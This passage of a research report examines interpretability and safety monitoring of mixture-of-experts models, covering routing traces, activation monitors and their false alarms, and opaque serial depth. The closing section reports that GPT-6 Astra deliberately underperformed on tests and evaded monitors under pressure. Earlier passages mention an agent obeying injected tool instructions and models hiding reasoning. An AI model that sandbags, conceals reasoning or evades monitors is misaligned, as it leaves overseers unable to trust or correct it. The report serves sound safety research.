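Comparing OLMoE with OLMo-7B doesn't remove these problems. It rules out total parameters as the explanation, but OLMoE has about three times as many feed-forward neurons (1.05 million versus 0.35 million) because each of its neurons has fewer weights. A model with more neurons has more chances to represent a concept with its own neuron, with or without a router.

The conclusion may still be right, because the toy models predict it and a consistent difference across 12 models is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. But the size of the advantage is unknown. A fair control would divide each dense layer into as many groups of neurons as an MoE has experts, test each group on an equally small and unbalanced set of tokens, and pick the best group.

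### What does an expert do?

If a person can describe an expert's role, researchers have less need to study its neurons one by one, and the record of which experts ran might even help to detect a model's behaviour. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label all the experts in selected layers of three MoEs, about 1,100 in total. For each expert, they found the 40 short passages in which its output was largest. The language model read 20 of these and wrote a one-sentence label. In a second run, the same model used the label to separate ten of the remaining passages from ten that belonged to other experts in the layer.

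Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. They describe narrow tasks more often than broad subjects. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and another completes terms from role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with Iranian provinces and districts.

The scores apply only to the passages where an expert's output was largest. The researchers searched 2 million tokens, so an average OLMoE expert ran on about 250,000 of them. Its 40 passages contain at most 1,280 tokens. An expert could close brackets when its output is largest and do something else the rest of the time, and the test wouldn't detect it.

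The language model that wrote the labels also wrote new sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and measured how much each expert contributed to the expected word. The labelled expert was usually among the top eight contributors, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this mostly confirms that the expert ran. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert was idle in 80% of cases, while an expert picked at random would be idle for 87.5% of tokens. The result is still useful because the experts ran consistently on the sentences written for them. The researchers didn't remove any experts, so the result doesn't show what the model would do without them.

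Herbst and colleagues also sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the words an expert promotes with the average for its layer. The differences were much larger with 5,000 clusters, which they take as a sign of narrow specialisation. But some increase is almost inevitable with finer clusters, because merging clusters can only hide differences.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that a typical expert has many unrelated specialities. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and one of OLMoE, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would pick it, then grouped descriptions of the features by meaning into about 50 clusters.

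An expert with a single subject would have all its features in one cluster. Random assignment would spread them over 16.6 clusters on average, according to the formula used earlier for the number of experts a batch needs. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so experts are more coherent than chance would make them, but far from having a single subject.

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that unrelated features rarely occur in the same token, so they can share an expert without interfering, just as A and B can share neurons. The second is that load balancing discourages experts from specializing in broad subjects. If a batch contains mostly legal text, the router must spread legal tokens over all the experts to keep the load even.

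The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Both reject the idea that one expert handles biology and another handles law. An expert that closes brackets might also have features from many subjects, so it would count as diverse if its features were sorted by meaning. The accounts disagree about whether one short sentence can describe an expert. Lasy and colleagues combined several features in each explanation, and a language model that used these explanations to predict routing scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. Explanations based on which words reach each expert scored 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b. These scores are lower than those of Herbst and colleagues' labels, but the tests used different examples.

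Other recent work also gives reason to doubt that experts have clear roles. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites findings that experts often respond to several unrelated things and that routing only weakly matches the subject categories people use. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that we shouldn't expect routing to follow human categories unless the training objective rewards it. However, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports clear roles for rank-1 experts, which are so small that each writes its output in a single direction. That fits the toy models, in which the narrowest experts had the least superposition, but it may not extend to experts with a thousand neurons.

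### Experts designed to be readable

Ordinary routers are trained to reduce loss, and any gain in interpretability is a side effect. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model designed to be interpretable. Its experts use ReLU, so most of their neurons are exactly zero for any given token. Its router estimates how many neurons would be active in each expert and picks the experts with the fewest.

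The researchers trained small models on written records of chess games, where the board position provides a known set of concepts to look for. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each fact about the board, averaged over many facts. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position. All the models in the table have the same number of active parameters.

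| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, better version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |

This is fairer evidence for ordinary MoEs than the probing study, because Yang and colleagues counted neurons in idle experts as zero instead of leaving out the tokens those experts didn't process. Every model had to recognise the same facts in the same games. The MoEs still had the advantage of being wider, with eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, or 16,384 per layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense model.

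Width may explain much of the gain. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues widened a dense chess model to 8,192 neurons per layer, and its coverage reached 0.53. This is higher than MoE-X's in the main test, although the set-ups may differ too much for a direct comparison. Routing may therefore help mainly because it reduces the compute a very wide layer needs.

ReLU accounts for most of MoE-X's advantage over the ordinary MoE. Adding it to the experts cut the average number of non-zero neurons from about 4,091 to 166 and raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829. The special router raised the score by only another 0.011. However, a dense model with ReLU scored slightly worse than the dense model in the table, so zero activations alone were not enough to improve the score.

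On ordinary web text, the small version of MoE-X did worse than an ordinary MoE, with a perplexity of 19.4 against 18.4 (a loss 0.06 higher), but the medium version did better than its ordinary counterpart, with 14.8 against 15.4. These models had at most 555 million active parameters, so the results don't show whether the design would remain competitive in a large model.

Monet, a design by Jungwoo Park and colleagues, also aims to give each expert a single meaning, but divides its layers into far more experts. In this test it was less readable than the dense model, though its loss was the lowest in the table. Yang and colleagues suspect that the way Monet computes its routing scores links the experts to one another. They were testing a competitor's design, and only on chess, so Monet might do better in other tests.

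### Removing weights instead of skipping experts

OpenAI researchers have produced the most detailed explanations, using networks in which most weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The same weights are zero for every token, so this method is closer to pruning during training than to routing. In an MoE, almost all weights are non-zero, but most are not used for a given token.

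A neuron with only a few connections is easier to trace. For 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of each model as they could while keeping it accurate on the task, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss.

One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. When the researchers removed the small circuits from the network, performance on the corresponding tasks collapsed.

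To decide whether a list in the code is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers also predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model miss the nesting, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. This is much stronger evidence of understanding than a label that fits an expert's top passages, because the explanation predicted behaviour that the researchers hadn't used to find it.

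Each explanation took about a day of researcher time, and the researchers chose the three tasks because they seemed simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from circuits to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have a meaning of their own, far more than in dense models.

Weight sparsity severely reduces a model's capability. With total size fixed, removing more weights makes a model easier to interpret but raises its loss. Making the model larger improves both interpretability and loss, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Kimi K3 activates more than a thousand times that many for each token. Gao and colleagues describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and as unlikely ever to match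 the most capable models. As a possible workaround, they have begun training weight-sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with small networks that translate between the two. Researchers could then study a particular behaviour in the more readable sparse model.

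## Does limiting activation help or hinder monitoring?

Running only some experts for each token doesn't make a model much harder to monitor. A mixture-of-experts model still produces the activations that current monitors read for every token. The router's choices provide an extra signal that takes little compute to record, though it appears to be weak in Mixtral. The main drawback is that tests can miss experts that rarely run. For monitoring written reasoning, the number of layers matters much more than the number of experts.

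### What a monitor can read

A monitor is a program that checks a model's text or activations while the model runs and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. The table lists the internal signals a monitor could use in an MoE, with their sizes for Mixtral at two bytes per number. The routing trace takes only three bits per chosen expert.

| Signal | Exists for | Size per token |
|---|---|---|
| Token's vector after each layer | every token | 262 kilobytes |
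| Neurons inside experts | only tokens that those experts process | 1.8 megabytes |
| Routing trace | every token | 24 bytes |

The residual stream vector is probably the most useful signal for monitoring, because attention and experts both add their output to it. A probe that reads this vector works the same way in a mixture-of-experts model as in a dense model.

A probe on the neurons inside one expert has much less training data, because it can use only the tokens that expert processes. Motif 3 runs 8 of its 384 experts for each token, so an average expert would process about 2% of tokens, or about 104 out of 5,000 labelled ones. Sparser models may have somewhat cleaner neurons, but a developer would need far more labelled text to train probes on them.

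Experts that don't run produce no activations for a monitor to read. No relevant information is lost for the current token, since an idle expert can't affect the output. Running the idle experts separately would show what they would have contributed, but it would use the compute that routing is meant to save.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a current activation monitor that uses a small network trained to recognise 23 elements of behaviour, such as making a threat or discussing tax, from a model's activations. An operator combines these elements into rules. One rule for catching tax scams raises an alarm if a conversation contains both threats and talk of tax. The monitor added 0.21 milliseconds per token to the model's 31.8.

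GAVEL reads the output of attention. Using this output, it detected 95.5% of the elements on average, compared with 82.3% using the output of the feed-forward blocks. Attention runs for every token in an MoE, so the same method should work there with little change. This still needs testing, because the experiments used dense models (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B).

The false alarm rate was at most 2% for any kind of misuse on the researchers' own test conversations, which a language model had written. On a public collection of ordinary chats, the rate was 8.8%, so an operator checking a million such chats a day would get 88,000 false alarms.

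### Experts that tests miss

Developers test a model on a limited amount of text before they release it. If the router picks an expert with probability $p$ for each token, a test of $n$ tokens runs that expert $np$ times on average. If tokens are independent, the chance that it never runs is

$$(1 - p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

For a test of a million tokens, this gives:

| How often the router picks the expert | Expected runs | Chance that it never runs |
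|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10,000 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 token in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 token in 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 token in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |

Lan's recordings showed that neighbouring tokens often share experts, so the second row may understate the chance of missing this expert. If it always ran for ten tokens in a row, the test would contain only one such run on average, and the chance of missing the expert would rise from 0.005% to 37%.

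Ten runs are also too few to learn much about an expert. Herbst and colleagues' probes, for example, needed 2,500 examples of each concept. Collecting that many tokens from an expert that runs on one token in 100,000 would take 250 million tokens of text.

These rates are hypothetical, and load balancing makes them less likely. An average routed expert in Kimi K3 runs for 1.8% of tokens. But developers balance the load on training text, and a test may contain a very different mix. Suppose an expert runs for 10% of tokens in program code and almost never elsewhere. If code makes up a fifth of the training text, the expert runs for 2% of training tokens, which is close to the Kimi K3 average. If a test has one token of code in 10,000 and the rest is English questions, the same expert runs once in 100,000 tokens.

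Testing can miss rare behaviour in a dense model too. In an MoE, developers can find some of the gaps by checking the routing trace for experts the tests rarely used, then looking for text that uses them. Software testers similarly check which lines of a program their tests execute. Tests that reach every expert still leave many combinations of experts untested.

### Warning about unfamiliar patterns

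A monitor could also raise an alarm in use when a model relies on experts that rarely ran in testing. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, monitored image classifiers for unfamiliar activation patterns. For every training image that the classifier got right, they recorded which neurons in a late layer had outputs above zero. The monitor then gave a warning if a new image's pattern differed from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a set number of neurons.

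The table shows their results for handwritten digits. The last column is calculated from the other two percentages and the classifier's overall error rate of 1.19%.

| Differences allowed | Images flagged | Errors among flagged images | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

A stricter monitor catches more errors but gives many more false warnings. With two differences allowed, nearly a third of its warnings are correct, but it misses five out of six errors. A similar monitor for stop signs flagged 4.58% of images, and the classifier had misclassified more than half of them.

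A routing trace is already a pattern of this kind, because each expert either runs or doesn't. But exact matching would not work in a large MoE. There are too many combinations to store, and Ma and colleagues found that rounding differences can change at least one expert choice for most tokens. A practical monitor would need a looser comparison, such as one based on how often each expert ran over a whole passage.

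### Harmless and harmful prompts in Mixtral

A routing trace can help catch misuse only if harmful requests use different experts from harmless ones, or the same experts in different proportions. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) gave Mixtral 8x7B ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. Siddiky measured how often the router picked each of the 256 experts across the model's 32 layers, and how sensitive the model's loss was to small changes in the router's parameters for that expert.

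| Measure | Shared by both groups | Leaning towards harmless prompts | Leaning towards harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the expert runs | 216 | 22 | 18 |
| Effect on the loss | 245 | 6 | 5 |

The two groups of prompts share most experts by either measure, and the remaining differences are small and spread over many layers. The experts whose frequency of use was most skewed towards harmful prompts included some in layers 3, 6, 12 and 16. Routing was most concentrated in layers 8 to 15, while the effect on the loss was concentrated in the last few layers. Even so, refusing a harmful request may depend on relatively few components in some models.

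The number of shared experts depends on a threshold that Siddiky set by hand. An expert counts as shared by frequency if the percentage of the layer's choices that go to it differs by less than 5 points between the two groups of prompts. If all experts were chosen equally often, each would get 12.5%. An expert that gets 10% for harmless prompts and 14.9% for harmful ones would therefore count as shared, even though it runs about one and a half times as often for the harmful ones. On the other hand, each group has only ten prompts, and the prompts probably differ in subject as well as in harmfulness. Some of the 40 experts that lean one way might do the same for two random groups of harmless prompts.

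Rarely used experts don't seem to be a problem in Mixtral. For the harmless prompts, 229 of the 256 experts accounted for 95% of all choices. The remaining 27 each received about 6% of their layer's choices on average, roughly half an even share.

Models with more, smaller experts may behave differently. Mixtral picks 2 experts out of 8, which conveys at most 4.8 bits per layer, while Motif 3 picks 8 out of 384, which can convey up to 53. A monitor could therefore distinguish kinds of text much more finely from Motif 3's routing trace than from Mixtral's. But each expert in Motif 3 would run for fewer tokens, so the monitor would need more text to estimate how often it runs.

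### Does a routing trace add information?

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a simple argument that activations cannot reveal anything that isn't already in the text. Let $O$ be everything the monitor could observe without looking inside the model, $A$ the activations, and $Y$ what the monitor wants to predict, such as whether the model will carry out a harmful action. If the model's parameters are fixed and its arithmetic is deterministic, then $O$ determines $A$, so

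$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0.$$

Someone who already knows $O$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from $A$, because they could recompute the activations from the text and apply any rule that uses them.

This applies to a monitor with unlimited compute. Real monitors have limited compute, and activations can save them a great deal of work. For example, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so a list of the factors adds no information, but it saves someone from having to find them.

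The same argument applies to routing traces. The text determines each token's vector, and the vector determines which experts the router picks. Each step can lose information but can't add any, so an ideal monitor can learn no more from a trace than from the vectors, and no more from the vectors than from the text.

In practice, if a monitor has only the model's final answer, and not the instructions or written reasoning that came before it, the trace can still add information about the missing text. Routing can also depend on other users' requests, because of rounding or because an expert is full, so the text doesn't fully determine it. But the extra information from other users' requests is mostly about server load and is unlikely to help a monitor predict harm.

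One of GAVEL's tests shows that misuse can be much easier to detect from activations than from text. On straightforward conversations, GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL by reading the text alone. When the conversations also contained a lot of harmless chatter, GPT-4 still had the relevant text, but its detection rate fell as low as 12% for one kind of misuse, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% for every kind. A routing trace contains far less information than the activations GAVEL reads, so it may not help as much. But the model computes it anyway, and Mixtral's routing trace for a million tokens fits into 24 megabytes.

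### From a score to an alarm

A monitor that ranks examples well can still be useless as an alarm. Researchers often measure this ranking with AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Gao tested a probe on an agent that used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and sometimes followed malicious instructions hidden in the results of its tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hidden instruction at least once in ten attempts. This can happen when a few safe cases get very high scores, which pushes the threshold above the scores of the unsafe cases. For two of the monitors, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 19% to 20%.

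The sample was small, with slightly fewer than the 40 unsafe cases that Gao had set in advance as a minimum. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with text caught 64% and 72% of unsafe cases at the 5% setting. Activation monitors can therefore work as alarms, but a high AUROC isn't enough to show that a particular monitor does.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent checks, the chance of at least one is

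$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 40\%.$$

An agent may write thousands of tokens, and a monitor that checked the routing of each one separately would almost certainly raise a false alarm. Developers would therefore have to set the threshold for the whole task. To be 95% confident of keeping the false alarm rate below 5%, they would need at least 59 independent safe tasks for calibration, according to Gao's formula.

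If an operator reduces the number of active experts or skips more neurons after setting the monitor's threshold, the activations change. The operator may then need to recalibrate the monitor, even if the model's answers look much the same.

### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Monitoring a chain of thought avoids some of these difficulties because people can read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans there. It may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't have to, or the task may be too hard to do without writing it out. The second is more reliable, because a model can lose a tendency through training.

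The argument that hard tasks require writing depends on how information moves through a transformer. Within a forward pass, information moves up from layer to layer and attention carries it across to later tokens, but it never moves down to an earlier layer. The last layer's result can reach the first layer only when the model writes a token and then reads it.

This limits how many steps in a row a model can do without writing anything. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and each layer can do one step. A model with 93 layers, like Kimi K3, would need at least 11 passes, so it would have to write at least ten tokens before finishing. Real layers can do more than one simple step, but there is still a limit.

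Even when a model has to write something, the text may not be revealing. Korbak and colleagues expect people to understand it by default, because models learn to write from human text. But training that rewards only correct answers could make the reasoning less readable, and training on the reasoning itself could teach a model to leave out whatever looks bad. A model might also write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

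### Experts add width, layers add depth

The experts in a layer run in parallel, so using more of them adds computation to the layer but doesn't let it do more steps in sequence. Expert routing therefore limits a network's width, while skipping layers limits its depth, which the argument about written reasoning depends on.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of simple operations a model can do between points that people can read, such as written tokens. Each operation can combine at most two numbers. Adding 4,096 numbers therefore takes 12 rounds, because each round adds them in pairs and halves how many are left.

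Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different definition and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of a token's vector, and $S$ the length of the text in tokens. The brackets round up to a whole number. For 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 4,920. Doubling the vector length raises the depth to only 5,160, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 9,840.

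Splitting a feed-forward block into experts hardly changes this. If a layer runs eight experts, each an eighth as wide as the original block, the sums inside each expert take three fewer rounds, but combining the eight outputs takes three more. The router may add a few rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that MoEs are likely to have a lower opaque serial depth than dense models. They applied an automatic calculator to an untrained MoE design with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active, and compared it with Google's dense Gemma 3 models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* adds a figure for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which, judging by its name, is an MoE with 26 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active.

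| Model | Upper limit on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Test MoE, 11 billion active | 4,096 |
| Gemma 3 12B, dense | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B, dense | 14,856 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |

The test MoE has 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48, which accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the total 2.75-fold difference. The rest must come from other design features, such as the MoE's shorter vectors. The MoE calculation used a text of only 512 tokens, but according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula, using a text that short would lower the dense model's limit by less than 2%. The comparison therefore shows that this MoE is shallow, but it doesn't show that routing is the cause.

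The last row, from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), is a reason not to generalise, because if Gemma 4 26B A4B is an MoE, it has a higher limit than a dense model of similar total size. All these figures are upper limits, so the true depths could also rank differently.

### Does sparsity keep models shallow?

Sparse activation could still reduce depth indirectly, by letting developers make a model bigger without adding layers. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown roughly as the number of active parameters to the power of 0.26. By that trend, a dense model with all of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters active would be about 2.4 times as deep as one with 104 billion active. A sparse model should therefore have to write down more of a long calculation than a dense model of equal total size, but the same amount as a dense model of equal compute.

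Sparse models could have a different disadvantage for monitoring. Extra experts mainly improve recall, so a sparse model might recall an answer that a dense model with the same compute would have to work out in writing. Opaque serial depth doesn't capture this, because it measures the length of a chain of operations, not how much information the model stores.

Two of the sparsest models in this report, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have unusually high depth for their number of layers, but not because of their experts. Kimi K3 uses a form of attention that carries information along the text in a longer chain of operations, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a normalisation procedure that runs twice in each of the 61 layers and repeats many small steps each time. Each run handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it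 can't do hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat this model's high depth as a flaw in their measure.

### Skipping and repeating layers

Letting tokens skip layers reduces the average number of layers a token goes through, but not necessarily the maximum. In Mixture-of-Depths, some tokens may still go through every layer, and attention can carry a partial result from one token to another token that the next layer processes. The longest possible chain of computation therefore stays about the same, so a monitor can't assume that the hardest reasoning used only the average number of layers. The same is true of early exit, unless the developer removes the later layers.

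Repeating layers has the opposite effect, which is a drawback of the looped MoEs described earlier. A looped model that passes each token through the whole network three times has three times the opaque serial depth of a single pass. But a looped model isn't always deeper than an ordinary one, since two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of standard transformers to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. In a looped transformer, doubling the number of passes would double the depth immediately. In one looped design, passes also share their stored keys and values, so a later token's early pass can use the result of an earlier token's late pass. Depth therefore grows with the length of the text.

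Reasoning in vectors instead of words could change a model's opaque serial depth far more than the choice between a dense model and an MoE does. If a model feeds its final vector back into the first layer 1,000 times without writing anything readable, its opaque serial depth is 1,000 times that of one pass.

### Why did GPT-6 Astra become harder to monitor?

A model can also become harder to monitor from one generation to the next without an obvious cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

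Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths. Shorter outputs are therefore unlikely to be the only reason Astra is harder to monitor.

OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That suggestion fits the argument that long reasoning has to pass through the written text.

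The cause of the decrease is unclear, and neither OpenAI nor Sheffield and colleagues attribute it to sparse activation. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, and mention reports that Astra may be a looped model. OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors if they were somewhat shallower than GPT-4.
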